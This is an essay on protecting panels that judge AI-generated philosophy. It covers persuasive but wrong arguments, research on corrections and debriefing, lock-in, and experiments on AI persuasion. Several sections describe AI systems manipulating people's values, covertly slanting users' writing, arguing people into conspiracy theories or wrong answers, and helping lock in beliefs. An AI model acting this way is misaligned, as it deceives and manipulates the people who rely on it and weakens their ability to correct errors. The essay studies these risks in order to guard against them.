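# Safeguards for People Who Read and Judge AI-Generated Philosophy

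## What is AI-generated philosophy, and why might its readers need protection?

AI-generated philosophy consists of philosophical arguments, theories or objections that come mainly from an AI system. Some people read it out of interest. A deliberator, such as an ethics committee member or a government adviser, reads it to reach a judgment that others may act on.

Imagine a panel of twelve people who must advise a government on digital minds, meaning conscious software, if anyone ever builds it. They ask an AI system whether such minds should count equally with humans, and it writes ten pages arguing that they should. The panel, which includes moral philosophers and a neuroscientist, spends a week raising every objection its members know, and the system answers each one. Half of the members were doubtful at first, but by Friday nearly all of them agree, and nobody can find a flaw in the argument.

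A mistake in either direction would be serious. Software is easy to copy, so if the panel wrongly accepts that every copy counts as much as a person, the interests of a billion copies could outweigh those of a large country. A law that gave those copies votes would be hard to repeal, because they would vote on the repeal. But if the argument is right and the panel rejects it, a society could own billions of beings whose interests matter as much as people's.

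After a week, the panel has learned that the argument convinces people like them. Part of that power may come from the argument being correct. The rest is appeal, which doesn't depend on correctness and comes from things like fluent prose, a vivid example, or a conclusion that makes readers feel generous. The panel members feel only the combined effect. They have also been exposed to the argument, meaning they have read it closely enough for it to change their views, so they can no longer judge it as they would have on Monday.

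### What a machine can check

Many mathematical questions are verifiable, meaning that people can check an answer independently of whether they find it convincing. If the panel were judging mathematics, it could often use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If an AI's proof passes, a reader who dislikes it or can't follow it can still know that the theorem follows from the axioms. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

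Now take the panel's argument, cut down to its skeleton:

1. Beings with the same kinds of experience have equal moral weight.
2. Some future digital minds will have the same kinds of experience as humans.
3. So some future digital minds will have the same moral weight as humans.

Lean can confirm that line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but it cannot test whether those two lines are true. Line 1 is a moral claim that many philosophers dispute, and line 2 depends on an unsettled theory of consciousness. Lean would also miss a change in meaning outside the formal version, for example from "equal moral weight" to "equal voting rights". Readers still have to judge all of these points themselves.

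Some developers are already building such tools. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that investigates sources, develops arguments, examines objections and uses Lean on the arguments it has formalized. It records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion. The aim is "philosophy on demand", quick enough to inform consequential decisions. Such a record would help the panel find the premise the conclusion most depends on, though the panel would still have to decide whether to believe it.

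Philosophers also lack many of the shared standards that mathematicians use to recognize an achievement. *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) draws this contrast in a Crooked Timber blog post written after OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated mathematics in October. According to the post, professional philosophy has no list of open questions that the field treats as important, and no consensus on what matters. So an AI's achievements in ethics can't be measured by counting how many problems it solves from an agreed list.

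Questions can be answerable even when their answers can't be verified. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an August 2026 guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know plenty of things they can't check. They know that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Philosophers have plausibly learned that logical positivism, once a respected theory of meaning, is false. It would be strange to hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people.

 

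### How good AI philosophy is in 2026

Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers as worse than those of PhD students and professionals but better than those of most undergraduates. This is one reader's untested impression. The essay also gives "maybe 60% odds" that humanity could, in principle, develop AI systems able to answer important moral questions correctly. That estimate has no date, and it concerns what is possible, which may differ a lot from what companies will build. More important for the panel, the essay claims that even AIs that miss the right answers would probably come closer to them than humans do. If so, deliberators who refuse all AI philosophy out of caution will make worse judgments as a result.

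In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had mostly written. Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares this to a heavy-handed supervisor's work with a PhD student. The publication seems to suggest that AI philosophy is better than Bentham's Bulldog judges it to be. But the journal knew Claude had written most of the article and, according to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*, wanted to start a debate about AI and scholarship, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than an ordinary one.

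Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software over 11,954 philosophy papers from 2021 to 2026. The 12% figure is the estimate for 2026. It depends on the choice of detector and the accepted rate of false alarms, and it measures the amount of AI text, not its quality.

Several people who handle AI-generated papers say the papers seem better than they are. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), says AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper" (produce one from a single request). The problem is not new.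 The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) cites work in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, produced passages comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and notes that the imitation was especially convincing to non-specialists.

Measurement is harder because it relies on human judgment. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models by how closely their judgments of philosophical arguments match those of a human rater, Emery Cooper. Newer and larger models generally do better. GPT-5 beats GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beats Claude Opus 3. That is decent evidence of improvement, and stronger models have come out since. But the ranking measures agreement with one person, so a model that judged an argument better than Cooper did would lose marks for disagreeing.

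In a broader test, the *AI Philosophy Competition* invited essays produced mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant made it. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organizers plan to announce results at the end of January. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the prizes will show only which essays most impressed expert readers.

In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, holds that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. One commenter said both parts of that claim could be challenged, but the rest of Schwitzgebel's argument holds even if the models catch up. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they rely on indirect evidence that a text deserves to be taken seriously, such as the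 fact that an expert chose its words. Schwitzgebel also worries that readers can absorb presuppositions hidden in an author's phrasing without noticing. Another commenter, struggling with a hard passage from Claude, realized that with human authors they had always assumed the effort would pay off. The panel can't make that assumption about AI-generated philosophy and has little to replace it with.

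### Wrong but persuasive

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai described how an AI could do damage even while trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that happen to trigger a wrong response, and in situations unlike those they learned from. Dai sees no reason to think human values are less prone to such failures. An AI that tries to find out what people most want may in effect be searching for inputs that make their judgment fail. In answering their requests, it could produce moral arguments that are "wrong but extremely persuasive".

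An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a careful panel. Suppose an AI drafts 100 arguments, of which 20 are sound. The panel passes all 20 and finds the flaw in three quarters of the other 80. That leaves 40 arguments in which the panel found no flaw, and half of them are wrong. If a later model writes so well that the panel finds only half of the flaws, 60 arguments pass and two thirds of them are wrong. A better model may also draft more arguments that are sound, which would lower the share of wrong ones. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and it is very hard to answer in philosophy because someone would need to know independently which arguments were sound.

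Dai treats deliberate manipulation as a separate problem. In a world of many AI systems, some will serve other owners or no human at all, and their operators will have reasons to change people's values to their own advantage. Dai thinks attack is easier than defense. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also stunt one's own moral development.

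Deliberate deception and honest error call for different precautions. Against a hostile system, it helps to ask who built it, what it gains and whether it is hiding something. A well-meaning system could pass all of those checks, rate its own argument as sound, and still mislead its readers. Safeguards against honest error therefore have to address the argument itself or how people read it.

Dai's later essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, from 2019, explains why such errors could matter so much. A good long-term future seems to depend on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and Dai lists five ways this might happen:

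1. People solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans.
4. Everyone halts technological progress for a long period of reflection, perhaps thousands of years or more.
5. AI systems stay under the control of their users, enough of whom care about getting philosophy right, and the systems keep those users safe in the meantime.

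Each route looks hard to complete without something going wrong. Dai thinks there is a significant chance that humanity gets lucky and the questions turn out to be easier than they look, but would rather not rely on it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about the fifth route. Shah argued in the comments that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their values drifting, and that a cautious AI under their control would take care not to corrupt them. Dai replied that caution may not be enough, because even a cautious AI must ask its overseers questions, and those questions could corrupt them. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it had a theory of which ones were safe. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can help build such a theory, which Dai doubted because the theory would itself be difficult philosophy.

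Readers may also be able to protect themselves. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can recognize good philosophy above their own level, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, is doing excellent work than to match it. That seems true of skill, but it is less reassuring about conclusions, because excellent philosophers contradict one another. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian might reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian. The panel may therefore be right that its ten pages are brilliant and still be wrong to accept their conclusion.

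### Four safeguards and two tests

Readers who refuse to read AI philosophy would avoid its errors but also lose its help. They may not be able to refuse for long, since Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Four proposals try to keep the help while limiting the harm from its errors.

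- Staged exposure means showing an argument to a small group, waiting, and widening the audience only if no harm appears.
- An unexposed group consists of deliberators who stay away from an argument so that others can compare their views with those of its readers.
- Adversarial review gives people or AI systems the task of defeating an argument before its release.
- Limits on persuasive optimization restrict how far developers train or select AI output for how much it changes or pleases its readers.

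One test of each safeguard is how much of the value of AI philosophy it keeps. A filter that blocks every bad argument but also most of the good ones might leave readers worse off than no filter, especially if they started out with the wrong view.

The other test is whether people can still recover through later reflection, the thinking they do after exposure. To recover, they must find the mistaken change of view and undo both the change and its effects. Lock-in is a decision that makes those effects permanent, whatever people come to think later. If the panel recommends a ten-year trial of limited legal protections for digital minds, a successor panel that spots the flaw can still let the trial lapse, but it could not revoke an unamendable right to vote if the first panel had recommended that instead.

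## Why might later reflection fail to correct a bad argument?

A persuasive argument can undermine all the conditions needed to correct it later. Suppose the panel's argument about digital minds, which the members accepted on Friday, was wrong. They have years left to reconsider, and philosophers do change their minds. But to correct the error, someone has to be looking for it, people have to be able to recognize it when they see it, the others have to listen, and they must still be in a position to do something about it.

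### How a mistake becomes hard to undo

An argument can change the standards that people later use to judge it. Before reading the ten pages, most members would have said that something must be wrong with an argument if it lets a billion copies of one program outweigh a country. Suppose page seven argues that this reaction is an evolved prejudice. Members who accept page seven stop treating the reaction as evidence. When a critic later brings up the billion copies, they dismiss as prejudice an objection that would once have kept them from accepting the argument.

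Dismissing moral intuitions, as the argument does on page seven, is sometimes correct, which makes the problem harder. Many people have rightly given up strong moral reactions that were only prejudice, so the panel can't simply make it a rule to return to its old standards. To recover from a bad argument, members need at least one standard that they accepted before reading it and still accept afterward. Consistency might be such a standard. If the reason given on page seven for dismissing intuitions that favor humans is that evolution produced them, a reviewer can point out that evolution also produced the intuition that suffering is bad, which the rest of the argument relies on. This objection doesn't depend on any intuition that the panel has rejected.

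The order in which people meet arguments may also matter. The forum post *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* says there is "a decent chance" that moral progress is very path-dependent, meaning that the views people end up with depend heavily on how they got there. Two equally thoughtful panels could then settle on different standards because they had read different AI essays first, and each would think the other was wrong.

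The view can also spread until hardly anyone is looking for the flaw. Panel members teach students, advise colleagues and help choose the next panel. People who might have attacked the argument start working out its consequences instead. If each remaining dissenter independently has a 2% chance of finding the flaw in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it that year is about 87% with 100 dissenters and about 10% with five. But a hundred dissenters who repeat the same weak objection are little more likely to find it than one. Correction depends on preserving a group of competent people who disagree for different reasons, with enough time and money to keep working and some audience for what they find.

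People may spread a new view less readily than they adopt it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue for conspiracy theories that American participants were unsure about. In one experiment, participants also drafted social media posts. Three of the four AI models raised private belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, but the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory rose by less than nine percentage points. This is mildly encouraging, but posting a conspiracy theory can damage someone's reputation, and endorsing a generous-sounding argument about digital minds probably wouldn't. Counting dissenters by what people say in public may also give too high a number, because some people are persuaded but don't say so.

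Exposure can also change whom people trust. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Trust rose slightly more among people whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory (0.52 points) than among people whom it had argued out of one (0.37 points). The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which people trusted flattering AI responses more, were more likely to return to them, and often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

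If the panel comes to trust the system that wrote the ten pages, it will probably ask the same system to assess new objections. A flaw in the system's reasoning could then affect both the argument and the assessment of those objections. The extra trust may be deserved, but to correct a mistake, the panel needs at least one adviser it would still believe if that adviser said the system was wrong.

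All of this makes recovery slower or less likely, and lock-in can rule it out. Dai worries about people who fall for a bad idea and then ask their AI systems to lock in their beliefs or values. This could happen without any law, for example if someone told an AI assistant to screen everything they read to keep their convictions intact. A decision can also be legally reversible but have irreversible effects. If the panel approves the creation of a billion digital minds, a later panel can withdraw the approval, but the minds will exist and may have interests of their own. If the panel wrongly rejects the argument and a company deletes such minds, a later change of view won't bring them back. So somebody must keep both the authority to reverse the decision and a practical way to undo its effects.

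### What happens when someone retracts a claim

Even in the best case, where someone finds the flaw, everyone believes them, and nothing binding has happened yet, readers' views may not return to where they were. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments on factual claims that the researchers knew to be false. In philosophy, no one can be that certain which side needs correcting, so the panel's problem is probably harder than the one in these experiments.

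Many people keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it, and a later one corrects this. When participants are then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids. The effect occurs even in people who remember the correction or were warned that misinformation tends to persist. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation*, corrections typically reduce reliance on a false claim but often leave it higher than in people who never saw the claim.

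Misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected, but on average the remaining effect is small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and estimated it at r = −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections removed the whole effect. They also found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. All three conditions would apply to a panel that spent a week on an argument it respected and learned of the flaw a year later.

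Whether a correction seems to work can depend on what it is compared with. Chan and Albarracín concluded from a meta-analysis that corrections of scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of d = 0.11 (d expresses a difference in standard deviations). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined how far a correction moves people away from the false claim with how far they remain from people who never saw it, which the meta-analysis had counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing.

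By Simmons's calculation, the correction effect taken separately was 0.48 and the persistence effect was 0.39. People corrected their beliefs, "just not all the way". In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, and give the correction effect as 0.39. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much. Persistence matters more for the panel, because recovery means returning to the view members would have held without the mistake.

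Chan and Albarracin also cite their earlier meta-analysis, which covered misinformation more broadly and found much larger correction effects, between 1.14 and 1.33. It also found that false claims persisted more after correction when people had come up with their own supporting reasons, which deliberators do as part of their job.

Researchers who mislead participants usually have to debrief them afterward, so debriefings offer another test. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that COVID-19 misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who got a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who saw no misinformation, and the difference between the two groups could have been chance. Standard debriefings did better with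 harmless myths, such as the one about toilets flushing in opposite directions in each hemisphere. The team then tried a stronger version that gave participants a detailed fact-check soon after exposure and a box to tick to affirm that they had seen false information. It improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Some people may have ticked the box without meaning it, and the team didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

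The effects of other careful debriefings have lasted at least a few days. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 52% of participants believed in an event that had never happened. Debriefing cut this to 6.8%, and three days later it was 8%. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented COVID-19 stories and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs had declined, and the small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they didn't want to leave anyone misinformed in mid-2020. Without an undebriefed group for comparison, ordinary forgetting may explain part of the improvement.

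Over longer periods, forgetting can work against a correction. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, had 612 people rate 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 to 10. About two thirds of them then read corrections of the false statements and confirmations of the true ones. Everyone rated the statements again right away and a month later. The team measured how much of each correction wore off:

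b = (d − i) / (p − i)

The share of a correction that wears off is b = (d − i) / (p − i), where p is the rating before the correction, i is the rating immediately after it, and d is the delayed rating. If someone's rating drops from 8 to 2 and later rises to 5, b = (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5, so half of the correction has worn off. Memory explained 66% of the variation in b. Over the month, the rate of forgetting corrections quadrupled, while the rate of remembering but rejecting them stayed stable. Among those who believed false statements after a month, 57% thought the researchers had told them the statements were true. A registered report, *You don’t have to tell a story!*, likewise found that both memory and the effect of corrections weakened after a delay. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest repeating corrections.

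AI systems can also deliver corrections, but in all of the experiments described here, someone already knew which claims the AI should argue against. After their AI had raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, Costello and colleagues gave participants a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025 talked with an AI within days of the event. Their beliefs weakened more than those of people who discussed something irrelevant with the AI or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, only some analyses showed lower belief in other conspiracy theories.

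The experiments closest to philosophy had a worse result. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments with 2,582 people on writing about contested topics, such as the death penalty. Some of them got autocomplete suggestions that favored one side. Their attitudes moved toward that side, and most of them didn't notice. Telling them about the bias, before or afterward, didn't reduce the shift. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team because warnings and debriefings had protected people in earlier misinformation research.

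A likely explanation is that the debriefing gave people nothing specific to take back. Costello's team rebutted particular false claims, whereas a notice about bias does not rebut any of the reasons people were given. The participants had also worked the AI's suggestions into their own essays, and the suggestions had less influence when people merely read them. Telling the panel that its AI system tends to favor digital minds will probably work about as well as the notice did. Showing members exactly which step in an argument fails, and why, should work better.

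Attitudes may also outlast the beliefs that produced them. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, ran three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping people's attitudes after they learned it was false, even when the correction came immediately. But the evidence is mixed. *Did he or didn't he?*, which also tested impressions of people, found a small leftover effect in one experiment and none in two others. van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose that a false claim's effects persist partly because people draw further conclusions from it, for example that someone accused of fraud is dishonest. In a year, the panel will have drawn many further conclusions, about which companies behave badly or which colleagues are callous, and somebody would have to check those too.

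### Do people eventually abandon bad ideas?

These experiments last weeks or months, but the panel's mistake could matter for centuries. In 2021 Dai debated the longer-term prospects with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the comments on Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, pushes people toward whatever ideas spread most easily. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated.

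The essay proposes separating deliberation from competition. AI systems would compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while they took their time deciding what they wanted. People would then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gained. Pausing competition would also protect deliberation, but people would have to halt any economic development that could give someone an advantage later.

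Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side. People need to talk to one another to deliberate well, but any conversation can also be used to manipulate them. Groups could deliberate apart for a long time, but they wouldn't learn from each other and might have trouble trusting each other when they met again.

Separation also removes a check on bad thinking. A community that keeps making factual errors usually loses ground to communities that don't, but if capable AIs look after its interests, it can keep its errors indefinitely. Dai suggested that human deliberation may have got this far only because of competition. According to Dai, current norms of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest or because other societies adopted them to keep up. Beliefs also work partly as signals, as clothes do, so without competition these norms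 might drift like fashions.

Dai then asked how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, and estimated "easily >50%". Christiano guessed 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Christiano thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. Even with these lower estimates, Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, though it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

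From these numbers Dai inferred that Christiano must expect nearly everyone to "snap out of" bad ideas eventually, and asked why. Much of the disagreement depends on two rates: how often people discover a mistake, and how often they lock it in. If people have a 10% chance per decade of discovering a certain mistake and a 5% chance of locking it in, the chance that they discover it first is 10 / (10 + 5), or two thirds. If the risk of lock-in falls to 1% a decade, that chance rises to 10 / 11, about 91%. Christiano saw lock-in as the main source of the first 10% loss, which implies that preventing lock-in would avoid most of that loss.

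Dai worries that the rate of discovery won't stay at 10%. If people's reasoning deteriorates and the rate halves every decade, extra time helps very little. Their chance of ever discovering the mistake is then only about 19%, even if nobody locks anything in.

Neither side has strong evidence. Dai pointed to personal attacks becoming normal in local policy discussions, and to friends who were certain that hacked voting machines had stolen an election and couldn't be talked out of it. Those cases show that intelligent people can get stuck, but not that they stay stuck for centuries, and Dai claimed no direct evidence of that. Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding, and noted that violence and insecure property seem essential to many backsliding scenarios. Capable AI systems could protect people from both.

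The many terrible ideas that people have abandoned are weaker evidence for Christiano than they seem, because a list of errors that people have recovered from can only include errors they noticed. Many of those errors also did visible harm. If a government adopts a false theory of farming, the harvest fails, but if it adopts a false theory of which software is conscious, everything may seem to go well. Christiano considered whether communist China recovered only because it had failed to solve basic material problems, and didn't see much evidence for that. Even so, philosophical errors rarely cause failures that the people who believe them would recognize, so I would put the rate of discovery for the panel's question closer to Dai's pessimistic view than to Christiano's.

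### Measures that keep recovery possible

The simplest measure is a written record. Before opening the ten pages, each panel member could write down which answer they favor, how confident they are, whose judgment they trust, and what they would count as a refutation. Someone outside the panel would keep the records. Memory is a poor substitute, because many people in a study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues misremembered a simple true-or-false verdict after a month. The researchers also showed people their original ratings beneath each correction, so they would consider the old belief and the new information together, but didn't test that feature separately.

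A record can show that a member went from 30% to 85% confidence, but a good argument would have had the same effect. Records are more useful for catching changed standards. If a member wrote that no acceptable theory could let copies outvote a country, and no longer thinks so, the panel can ask them to defend the change without assuming the argument's conclusion. The member may still dismiss the old standard as prejudice. A record also can't show how a member's views would have developed without the argument, so a comparison with people who never read it would help. People who have put a view in writing may also cling to it, but keeping the records private until the review should help prevent this.

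A waiting period between accepting an argument and acting on it gives critics more time, but waiting alone may not help. Greene and Murphy describe a "sleeper effect", in which people remember the core of a message after forgetting the warnings that came with it. A panel that only waits a year might remember the argument's vivid example and forget the objections. It would do better to pay someone to keep looking for flaws, and to reread the strongest objections before the final vote.

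How long to wait depends on whom the delay harms. Christiano estimates that delaying space settlement loses about a billionth of its value per year, which would justify a long wait. But if digital minds are already suffering, each year of delay prolongs their suffering. Christiano imagined ten years or more for human deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic.

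If a law has an expiry date, its supporters must win a vote to keep it, whereas critics of an ordinary law must win a vote to end it. An expiry date helps when people have come to doubt the argument for the law but nobody wants to lead a repeal. It does nothing if everyone still believes the argument, because they will renew the law. It can also end good laws. If digital minds do deserve protection, a distracted legislature could let their rights lapse, and their owners could immediately delete them. A compromise would be to let the general policy expire but keep a ban on deletion until the review is complete. Some effects need limits from the start, whatever the expiry date. For example, a later panel would have far more options after a ten-year trial with a thousand digital minds than after one with a billion.

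Christiano preferred "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Under these restrictions, an AI system could refuse to lock in its owner's values or to enforce an agreement that nobody could ever revise. Christiano thought totalitarian governments, which people often associate with this danger, accounted for only a small part of it, and he wasn't sure that a global democracy would do better.

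It is hard to choose which commitments to restrict. Constitutions protect minorities because majorities can't easily change them, and a peace treaty does little good if either side can leave whenever it likes. Separating deliberation from competition might also require binding promises, such as promises to respect property and never go to war. Christiano suggested that people might agree on a process for making later decisions, flexible enough to cope with surprises, rather than try to settle the outcome now. That suggests restricting commitments that fix people's conclusions while allowing those that protect their ability to reconsider. The panel could then recommend a permanent right to challenge any law on digital minds, but not a permanent answer to whether such minds count equally.

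Some cases would be hard to classify. Giving digital minds a permanent right to vote would protect their part in future decisions, but it could also let a billion copies decide every vote. Somebody would also have to enforce the restrictions against people who feel certain they no longer need them. One option is to require two votes, ten years apart, to lift a restriction, and to pay critics to argue against lifting it in the meantime.

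## How far do AI arguments move people, and does the change last?

Sealed records, waiting periods and expiry dates all take time or money, so they are worth having only if AI arguments can change people's views a lot and the change lasts. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, but mostly with short chats about British or American public policy. How well the results apply to a panel that spends a week on digital minds is partly guesswork, and some apply much better than others.

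### AI against expert persuaders

In the toughest test so far, AI systems competed with people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

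Compared with the control chat, AI moved people by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and random members of the public by 4.7. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance.

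Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of person they talked to.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all kinds of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

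A philosophical argument contains few checkable facts, so this explanation may not apply to the panel's ten pages. But the panel also spent a week raising objections, and the system presumably answered each one at length within seconds, leaving members little time to think of a reply before the next answer arrived. They could slow the exchange by limiting the system to one short answer per objection and waiting until the next day to respond.

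In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), AI models moved people 41% to 52% further through conversation than through a written message. Members who only read the ten pages would therefore probably move less than members who argue with the system, but they would also miss one of the better ways to find a flaw.

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behavior. But Hackenburg's team notes that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated, so a survey of the panel's private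 opinions might poorly predict what its members will vote to recommend.

### Open and hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people over eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and the rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

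Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points aren't comparable with the 13 points in the debating experiments, which measure average movement along a scale.)

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through open persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside of studies, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

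This is reassuring about elections but much less so about deliberators. The panel's members asked for an argument and reading it is their job, so nobody has to force them to sit through it. Their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints.

The tiny effect of hidden persuasion might not apply to people who judge AI-generated philosophy either. Participants in the field experiment saw slanted material only when economic policy came up naturally, and most people probably don't discuss that with a chatbot often. A panel member who drafts every memo on digital minds with an AI assistant would see slanted material daily.

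The experiments with slanted autocomplete, in which warnings failed to protect people, are a better guide to that case. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, one short writing task moved participants about half a point toward the AI's view on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the whole scale, even when they didn't accept the suggested text. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an earlier study (2023), calls the shift it found "likely transient", but the researchers expected this and did not measure it.

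So hidden influence can be weak in casual conversation but still matter when it gets into people's own writing. The panel should probably be more careful about who drafts its report than about its members' casual conversations with chatbots.

### Why people go along with the AI

An AI can lead people toward wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while a persuader argued for an answer, which was sometimes correct and sometimes not. The persuader was either a person with a financial incentive to succeed or Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now far out of date. Claude was more persuasive whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so its influence affected their pay. The researchers could separate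 good influence from bad because the quiz had an answer key, which the panel lacks.

Claude's success may be partly due to emphatic wording, since a later version of the study traced some of the advantage to "maximizers" such as "completely". But in the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders and still won. Editing the emphasis out of an AI's prose probably won't remove much of its appeal.

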